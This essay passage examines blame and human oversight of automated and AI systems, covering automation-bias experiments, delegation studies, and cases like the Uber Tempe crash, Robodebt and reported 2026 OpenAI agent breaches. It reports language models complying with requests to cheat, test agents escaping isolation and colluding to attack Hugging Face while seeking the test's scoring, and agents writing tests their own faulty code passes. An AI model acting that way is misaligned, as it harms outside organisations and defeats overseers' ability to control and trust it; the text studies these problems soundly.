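Overseers may also lose the skill they need over months and years, which an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the more capable a system is, the less prepared people are to step in when it fails, and concludes that "Oversight degrades the overseer." The mammogram study gives some reason to worry, because the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting bad suggestions, and a radiologist who has always worked with AI might never build up that experience.

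### Eight errors a day

If 5% of the caseworker's 160 daily recommendations are wrong and she catches a quarter of the errors, she stops two of the eight each day and signs the other six. Over a five-day week, 30 households would lose a benefit they are entitled to.

She also has to accept the other 152 recommendations, which are correct. If she wrongly rejects three of them, the agency makes nine mistakes a day instead of the eight it would make without her. Wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly rejecting one are not equally bad, but an agency that counts only the errors its overseer catches will still overestimate how much she helps.

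Reading files properly would not solve the problem by itself. She has time to read 24 files a day, and if she picks them at random, they will contain on average 1.2 of the eight errors. Even if she caught every error in them, she would catch fewer than she does by skimming all 160.

She would do much better if she knew where to look, and the manual already contained that information. Suppose 24 of the day's files involve late wages and six of the eight errors are among them. If her screen marked those files and she read only them, she could catch all six.

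Planners sometimes assume much higher catch rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments in the main US food assistance programme, assumes that human reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, and also tests rates of 60% and 100%. Its reviewers have an easier job than the caseworker because the software flags the payments that look wrong, while she has to find errors in recommendations that the software presents as right. An agency that applied the 80% figure to her would expect her to miss fewer than two errors a day.

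### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 doctors with AI training. As in the 2025 trial, the researchers put errors into ChatGPT's recommendations for three of six patients. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

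The improvement is about half as large as the loss in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The doctors received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it is unclear which helped. The ratings may have helped by giving doctors a second opinion. If so, they will help less when all the models make the same mistake. A model may also be better at detecting an error that a researcher planted than one it would have made itself.

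Recchia and colleagues tried a different kind of second opinion in their first study, where half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. These participants moved less towards the model's answer than the others and did better on the questions it had got wrong. However, their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more, and the finding about wrong answers came from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Showing both arguments could still be useful where missing an error is much worse than a false alarm. For example, the agency's screen might show the best argument for continuing to pay the family, which could be that a single large payment from a former employer may be back wages.

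Several other remedies did little or nothing:

- **Research questions written by the AI.** In the second study, half of the freelancers also got a list of things to look up. They scored 73%, against 74% for the others. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.
- **Money.** Some of the freelancers earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer. They too became more confident in the model's wrong answers after their research.
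- **Explanations.** These do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The Commission's experiment showed professionals how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, and they followed the discriminatory system anyway.

The 2025 trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. All the doctors in the trial had this training, so untrained doctors might have done even worse.

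Other proposals are still untested. One is to make doctors confirm and document each AI recommendation before it enters a patient's record. This could make them think about the recommendation, or it could just add another click. An agency could also include files with known errors in a caseworker's workload. This would measure how many errors she catches and might keep her alert, but if one task that the AI gets right is enough to undo the effect of a visible failure, she would have to see such files very often.

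### From the laboratory to the caseworker's desk

None of these experiments measures how often professionals catch AI errors at work. The AI advice was wrong for half of the patients in the two ChatGPT trials, for 30% of the later mammograms and for a quarter of Recchia's questions. In an office where 5% of recommendations are wrong, people may be less watchful and miss a larger share of the errors. But professionals can also phone a claimant, ask a colleague and learn from earlier mistakes, and they have more reason to care about a real family than about a fictitious patient. Experiments also leave out pressure from supervisors to finish more files. The Wisconsin trial took place in a real court, but nobody planted errors there, so the trial can't show how many a judge would catch.

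Evidence that people often miss errors matters to the knowledge condition of blame only if a caseworker can meet that condition by having been able to notice the error, even if they didn't. Even then, the experiments measure how often people noticed errors, not whether they could have. Most drivers might miss a stop sign because it is hidden behind a tree or because they aren't looking.

The evidence is mixed on whether people can catch more errors by trying harder. People who could earn more by answering correctly still became more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that effort is not always enough. But people seem to have looked more closely, at least briefly, after a visible failure, so they can catch some of the errors they usually miss.

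The caseworker also had less control than her "reject" button appeared to give her. According to Faas and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues proposed that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (which tiredness can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. She had the power to intervene but lacked the knowledge, and eight hours under a quota may have reduced her concentration and motivation.

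These findings do not fully excuse the caseworker, and they count heavily against the director. He relied on her to catch the software's errors, though by 2026 anyone buying such a system can find published evidence that people in her position often miss them. If he never ran a test like the one Green proposes, it is hard for him to claim he could not have foreseen the errors she would miss.

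## Experiments and surveys on blame and delegation

If a newspaper reported what happened to the family, its readers might blame the caseworker, the director, the firm or the software. Psychologists study such reactions by giving people vignettes, short stories that usually end in harm, and asking how much blame each party deserves. Other experiments measure whether people behave worse when they hand a task to a machine than when they do it themselves.

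### When a driver and a car both make mistakes

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) used vignettes about cars that hit and killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in.

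When only the second driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver far more than the other, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made little difference. When both drivers made mistakes, people blamed humans more than machines, by about 17 points in the first study (786 participants). In the second study, the machine's blame score was 76 when a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, 60 when a human was supposed to monitor the machine, and 49 when the human was driving and the machine was the monitor.

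Some of this drop in blame may be fair, if a machine's maker is less to blame when someone else could also have prevented the crash. But the same reasoning applies to the human, who still received more blame. People also rated both drivers as equally competent, so they did not expect less of the machine.

The scores combine ratings of the car with ratings of the company, so they do not show how far people excused the company itself. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, nevertheless concluded in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to absolve manufacturers. The *Benavides* jury assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver but also ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages.

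The pattern is not universal. It disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

A human in the loop can therefore shift blame away from the firm, at least when the human also makes a mistake. If the finding extends beyond cars, people would blame the firm in the benefit case less than if its software had stopped the payments by itself.

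People who oversee an AI may judge responsibility differently from onlookers. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on how decision support affects responsibility, 274 people monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Their ratings of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not differ between conditions.

A company may also receive less blame if its AI seems human. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment about real-world wrongs involving AI, such as software that labelled photos in a racist way. Some versions of the cases gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who thought the AI had a more human-like mind blamed it more, and they blamed the company less when they had to divide the blame.

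*Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (Noh, 2025) reached a different conclusion, based on a meta-analysis of psychological experiments. When people hold an AI system responsible, they also hold its users, programmers and manufacturers responsible, even if they do not think these parties did anything wrong. The way researchers ask the question may explain the difference. Participants who rate each party separately can blame the machine without excusing the company, but when they have to divide a fixed amount of blame, giving more to the machine leaves less for the company.

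### Bail decisions and a war crime

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, surveyed 394 people in the United States about bail decisions. Each person read eight vignettes based on real defendants in Florida. In one survey, a human judge always followed advice from an AI program or another human judge. In the other, an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Participants then rated the adviser or decision-maker for eight kinds of responsibility.

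Participants blamed AI programs and humans about equally. However, blame and liability received the lowest ratings of the eight items rated, so the similarity may be partly because participants did not blame either much. They thought humans had more responsibility for carrying out and supervising the task, and more of the authority and skill it required.

Participants gave their highest ratings to answerability, the idea that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the advice or decision, and they expected this of AI programs almost as much as of humans. These ratings did not follow their ratings for blame, so people without philosophical training seem to separate the two ideas, much as Kiener does. The survey had no questions about the company that built the program or the judge who followed the advice, so it cannot show whether using software reduces the blame either receives.

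Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Danaher's retribution gap with a version of Sparrow's story about the bombing of surrendering soldiers. In this version, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory. Some of the 307 participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and the others read that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. All of them rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7. The table gives the differences in the ratings, measured in standard deviations.

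| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was with an AI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The average rating for the pilot and the general together did not differ significantly between the two versions and was above the midpoint of the scale in all three countries. So people seem to have moved responsibility from the pilot to the general instead of concluding that nobody was responsible. They also held the AI pilot fairly responsible, with ratings above the midpoint in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan.

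The general was still judged less harshly than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. Kneer and Christen also cite a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues, who found that superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to machines than when they delegated to people. Whether using a machine protects the person in charge may therefore depend on the situation, or on whether researchers ask about responsibility or punishment.

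### Cheating through a machine

People who expect a machine to take some of the blame may be more willing to use it for something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

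In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple machine to do it in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specify which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose a set of example reports that was honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
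| A machine with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half chose to, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or being seen that way. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to tell the machine to report, for example, a six when the die shows a one, which is plainly an instruction to lie. A person who instead turns a dial towards profit never has to mention false reports, even though the machine can only earn more by making them. He can tell himself or others that he only wanted a good result.

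Vagueness cannot fully explain the cheating, because people also cheated more when they wrote explicit rules than when they reported the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. The figure for the dial also needs some caution, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. People who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main results still held when Köbis and colleagues looked at the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

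In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for an AI agent. In about a quarter of the instructions, people asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. Many human agents instead reported the rolls honestly, although they would have earned more by following the instructions.

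In the fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. Machines complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, humans complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. This time, people asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents: on average, they told machines to declare 83% of the income and human agents to declare 85%.

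The best remedy was a sentence at the end of each user's instructions that explicitly banned false reports. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked on GPT-4, but the other three models still usually cheated in the die-roll task. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may comply less often with requests to cheat.

These results suggest how an agency could do wrong without anyone asking it to. A director could tell an AI agent to reduce spending on benefits as far as possible. He would not have to ask it to cut off families who are entitled to them, which a human official might refuse to do. He might also escape some of the blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used vignettes in which one agent tells another to make money, and the second decides to do it by hacking banks. Participants blamed the second agent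 more than the first, whether the second was a human or an AI system.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it improved behavior in a game where group members risk losing their money unless they contribute enough to a common fund. The die-roll task also leaves out much of what might restrain a director, such as auditors, colleagues and the prospect of meeting the families. Its participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, so it is weak evidence of what people would do for larger rewards.

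### Whether people deserve the blame they get

People can agree about whom to blame and still be wrong. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid. If blame requires control, these drivers do not deserve it. The public could blame the caseworker in the same way if it saw her click but did not know about the three minutes.

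Vignettes also measure quick judgments. Lima's participants took about ten minutes to complete a survey with eight vignettes. Kneer and Christen kept all native speakers who passed an attention test and spent at least 15 seconds reading the story and answering the first key question. Jurors and members of an inquiry, by contrast, hear evidence from both sides and have to justify their verdict to others. Participants also know that their ratings will not send anyone to prison.

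Experiments can test what philosophers assume about people's reactions. Sparrow wrote that we typically balk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death, but Kneer and Christen's participants mostly did not balk at it. This counts against his description of ordinary attitudes, but not against his argument that a machine cannot deserve punishment.

These studies partly support Danaher's claim that people want someone to punish. Kneer and Christen's participants still held someone responsible when the pilot was a machine, but the researchers asked about moral responsibility, not punishment, and a person can think the general is responsible without wanting him in prison. The low blame ratings in Lima's surveys suggest that people may also be less inclined to blame when the harm is less shocking than a massacre. None of these findings establishes Danaher's other premise,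 that sometimes nobody deserves punishment. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* examines the further question of whether people's inclination to punish means that they ought to.

Noh's finding is relevant to the dispute between Kiener and those who think responsibility requires fault. If people hold programmers and users responsible without thinking that they did wrong, Kiener's idea of responsibility without fault is consistent with how people ordinarily think. For philosophers who follow Strawson, such judgments are some evidence about what responsibility is. Matthias could reply that people are confusing responsibility with having helped to cause the harm.

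Köbis and colleagues' dial is also a good example against Matthias's premise that control requires predicting the particular event. At the middle settings, the machine changed a random selection of the rolls. A participant who picked one of these settings could not have known which rolls it would misreport, but he knew it would misreport some, and he picked that setting to earn more. It would be strange to excuse him because the machine selected the rolls.

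## Cases in which responsibility was contested

In a vignette, the researcher decides what happened and who could have prevented it, but after a real accident people may dispute those facts for years. Inquiries and courts settle only part of the dispute. A crash investigator looks for causes and a prosecutor looks for crimes, so neither has to work out everyone's share of the responsibility.

### The test car in Tempe

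On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was a human on the loop. Uber was both provider and deployer because it had built the driving system and was testing it with its own staff.

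The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, classifying her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

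At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, to allow for a false alarm and give the driver time to take over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking when it could only soften the impact.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break, and looked up about one second before the impact. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice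 Herzberg and start reacting, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Other people at Uber had months to reduce the risk of a crash. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking because their radar might have interfered with Uber's. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, which could have shown them that a driver was using a phone. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of the road. The company could therefore have predicted that somebody would cross there, even though it couldn't have known that Herzberg would do so that evening.

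When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed the frequency of its own radar so that Volvo's braking system could stay on.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of autonomous vehicle tests, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the company. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*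 (2019). The NTSB's findings of probable cause do not assign guilt or blame, and US law bars claimants from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

The county attorney's office responsible for Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the criminal case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not give reasons. The case then went back to the first office, and in September 2020 Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

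At that hearing, Newsday reports, the prosecutor said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that Uber should share the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time once the company had put her in the car without a second employee. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family long before the hearing, according to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Because of the plea there was no trial, so no jury compared Vasquez's failure with Uber's in the way that the jury in *Benavides* later compared a driver's with Tesla's.

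### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The front of the car protects the people inside, but in Elish's account the operator protects the system and is harmed in the process. The company that built the system can then present the technology as sound and the human as the faulty part.

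One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. This was a serious mistake, but no instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water there was, and for weeks managers had put off dealing with a faulty pipe. Newspapers reported that human error was to blame.

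Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, the radiation machine that Nissenbaum used to illustrate the problem of many hands. In that case, the press blamed the computer. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have had time to look beyond the person nearest to it.

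The Tempe crash fits this pattern. Within days, broadcasters were replaying a video of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, and the police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault. The NTSB published its first findings about the software two months after the crash.

Vasquez less clearly fits the definition of someone blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. Elish wrote before the NTSB finished its investigation and before the plea. According to the NTSB, Vasquez probably would have had enough time to react if she had been watching, and she could have put her phone away at any point in the trip. Her responsibility comes from choosing not to put it away.

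*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation. The NTSB's figures suggest that reacting was easier than continuing to watch a car that seldom needed her to intervene. Research on vigilance and the studies the NTSB cites show that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Uber gave her this task anyway, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and rarely checked how she was doing.

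Vasquez therefore deserved some blame, but only she received a criminal sentence for a failure that others had much more time to prevent. This may be a common form of the moral crumple zone, because people may be less likely to look for others to blame when the overseer really was at fault than when she did nothing wrong. The caseworker at the benefits agency fits the strict definition more closely because she had too little time to read the files.

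The crumple zone protected Uber only partly. The company still paid the family, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests there. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) expects blame to keep landing on the nearest operator unless organisations explicitly make people accountable for their roles. The Uber case shows that assigning roles isn't enough. Everyone knew what Vasquez's role was, and Uber had also put someone in charge of safety. That person was the head of operations, who had been given safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

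### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It used rule-based automation, not machine learning. The system applied a fixed formula, called income averaging, that anyone could have checked by hand.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she has no work, claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. Income averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights as A$500 each, so she appears to have hidden A$500 every time she claimed. The government then tells her that she may owe money and leaves her to find payslips that prove otherwise. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were many years old.

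Matthias's argument cannot excuse anyone here, because the formula did not learn and its errors were easy to predict. It misread irregular earnings much as the benefits agency's software misread the mother's back pay.

The Department of Human Services developed the proposal for the Robodebt scheme, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, put it forward in 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, found that the department's use of income averaging produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. It also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation by failing to ask an obvious question about conflicting advice. Morrison rejected this finding.

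Before Robodebt, staff had looked into such discrepancies, often by contacting employers. The scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt. Tribunal members reviewed some of the debts later, when recipients appealed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the department went on using income averaging on everyone else. A right to contest decisions does not stop a faulty system unless someone has to act on what the appeals reveal.

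For years, the recipients took the blame. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found that it had made many of them feel like criminals. Prime Minister Albanese quoted these findings in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when the report came out in July 2023. Those who gave evidence included mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and considered 1,092 submissions, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

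Taxpayers paid to put Australia's Robodebt scheme right, and the ministers and officials who had designed or defended it contributed none of the money. In a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021, the government refunded about A$750 million and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Dealing with those individuals took longer. The Royal Commission referred six officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal watchdog, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that the watchdog declined because the Royal Commission had already fully explored the officials' conduct, and because it had no power itself to punish anyone or compensate the victims. By then, a separate body that oversees the public service had found that seven current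 or former officials had breached their duties. Agencies could fine, reprimand or demote current officials, but they could do little to penalise those who had already left.

The watchdog later reversed its decision not to investigate. It heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report in March 2026. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article, complains that the outcome "all but exonerated" Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the department's former head, and that the public never saw the witnesses questioned.

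The watchdog was asking whether anyone had acted corruptly, and clearing someone of corruption does not show that he was blameless. An official can be careless, or avoid asking questions whose answers would be unwelcome, without being corrupt. By Aquinas's standard, a minister who neglects to find out what he can and should know is at fault even if no anti-corruption law applies to him.

Robodebt illustrates both the problem of many hands and what an inquiry with strong powers can do about it. The Royal Commission reconstructed who had proposed the scheme, who had received which advice and who had stayed silent, but it did so eight years after the scheme began.

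### Reported AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

Outsiders can reconstruct much less about military decisions. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. He based his article on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him the system had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army relied on it although a sample check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

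The Israeli military denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law.

If the officers are right, the review was too weak to count as meaningful human control. At twenty seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. More time would not have helped much if the officer spent it checking only that the target was a man. Being a man is very weak evidence of being a militant, so this check could not make the decision depend on whether the target was one. If 10% of the full list was wrong, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though this is not an estimate of how many of them the army attacked.

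Even on the officers' account, someone decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable and someone set the pace at which officers worked, so it does not follow that nobody was responsible. Himmelreich holds that commanders who control a risk in this way can be to blame for harm they did not foresee in detail. The officer with twenty seconds was in a similar position to the caseworker, but his mistakes could kill people. Longo describes how oversight rules can turn into prompts that an operator has to confirm, which leave her formally responsible but with no practical chance to disagree. He bases this on other people's research and has not measured how often it happens.

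If the military is right, analysts really checked each target, and the dispute is about a practice that its rules forbid. Both accounts could also be partly true, because an army may require independent checks that its officers skip under pressure. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and what they looked at would help settle the dispute, but the army controls those records.

The public dispute about Lavender does not give relatives the answer that Sparrow thinks they are owed. It concerns a general practice, and a family cannot use anonymous testimony about that practice to find out who approved the strike that killed their son.

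### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In 2026, AI agents harmed organisations that had never agreed to use them. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. OpenAI reported this in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

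The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same month. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

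One person would need nearly ten weeks of full-time work to read 70,000 messages at twenty seconds each, so no human in the loop could have kept up. Watching from outside the loop did not stop the attack either, since OpenAI traced it to its own agents only after the victim had made it public. The most useful precautions were therefore those OpenAI could have taken before the test began, such as better isolation. Baum and colleagues call this kind of work anticipatory oversight.

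OpenAI was both provider and deployer, so it could not pass the responsibility to a customer. A developer that tests how well agents can break into computers can foresee that they may break into the wrong ones, even if OpenAI may not have foreseen that hundreds of agents would cooperate against this particular company. No safety driver or caseworker had approved the harmful step, and public attention went to OpenAI. This is consistent with the idea that a human in the loop draws blame away from the firm, though a single incident is weak evidence.

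OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported. In September, according to Axios, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the breach. METR's investigation gave the public an account from outside OpenAI, but a Senate inquiry is closer to a forum in Bovens's sense.

A second case concerned a government. In September Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*. The agent had breached a Medicare portal. In October OpenAI was contrite before a parliamentary inquiry into the breaches, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches...*

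The company thus had to answer to an elected body soon after the breach became public. By contrast, Australia did not set up the Royal Commission into Robodebt until 2022, although the scheme had begun in 2015. One likely reason for the difference is that a government finds it easier to question a foreign company than its own ministers and officials. Another is that OpenAI had little to gain by denying that the agent was its own.

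OpenAI's contrition fits Kiener's idea of answerability, but it does not settle whether the company was careless, whether it owes anyone compensation, or whether the people who ran the portal had protected it well enough. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, is the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, an automated system that harmed the public. It has now been the target of someone else's automated system.

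### How developers oversee agents at work

Most people who oversee AI agents have only a few of them and no team of investigators. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they oversee agents. All three researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week.

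Much of the oversight took place before the agent acted. Some developers wrote standing instructions or listed files that the agent must never delete, though others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces, so that a mistake would affect less of the code and be easier to find. The developers had worked out these modest precautions for themselves.

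The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small and quick. When an agent went wrong, one developer found that correcting it midway seldom helped, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reviewing the finished code was the form of oversight they talked about most, and it was hard work. Agents produced a lot of code, and developers found it harder to understand than code they had written themselves. If they asked for a correction, the agent might change other parts as well, so they had to review everything again. They coped with four shortcuts:

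- They took the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, and reviewed the plan more closely than the code.
- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

The last one is the most worrying, because it means they relied on the agent most when they were least able to notice its mistakes. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and all of the lines "looked legit". Passing tests is better evidence, but developers sometimes let the agent write the tests too. If the agent has misunderstood the task, it may write a test that its faulty code passes. A good plan also doesn't show that the agent followed it.

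Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair, since nobody can read everything a fast agent writes. But the study does not show that the shortcuts are safe, because the interviews recorded only what developers said they did, and nobody counted the errors that got through. The sample was also small and came mostly from one rich company, and agents can now work for much longer without help than they could then. On longer tasks, developers who check an agent only after it has finished may discover problems too late.

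One developer used none of these shortcuts on serious projects and approved every line, because colleagues in meetings would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. This is only one person's explanation, but people may oversee AI more carefully if they expect someone to question them about the result. Employers could test this fairly cheaply. The caseworker had the opposite incentive, because her supervisor asked only about her speed.

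### What a list of scandals leaves out

The table sets out the five cases. The entries on Gaza depend on claims that the Israeli military denies.

| Case | Who could have prevented the harm | Who was formally in charge | Who took the blame | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe | Vasquez in the last few seconds; Uber's managers and engineers in the months before | Vasquez for the car, Uber for the test | Vasquez in court; Uber in the remarks of the NTSB's chairman | Uber, in a settlement with the family; Vasquez received probation |
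| Robodebt | Officials and ministers who could have checked the formula and the law | The ministers and department heads responsible for welfare | Welfare recipients at first, later officials and ministers | Taxpayers, through refunds and compensation |
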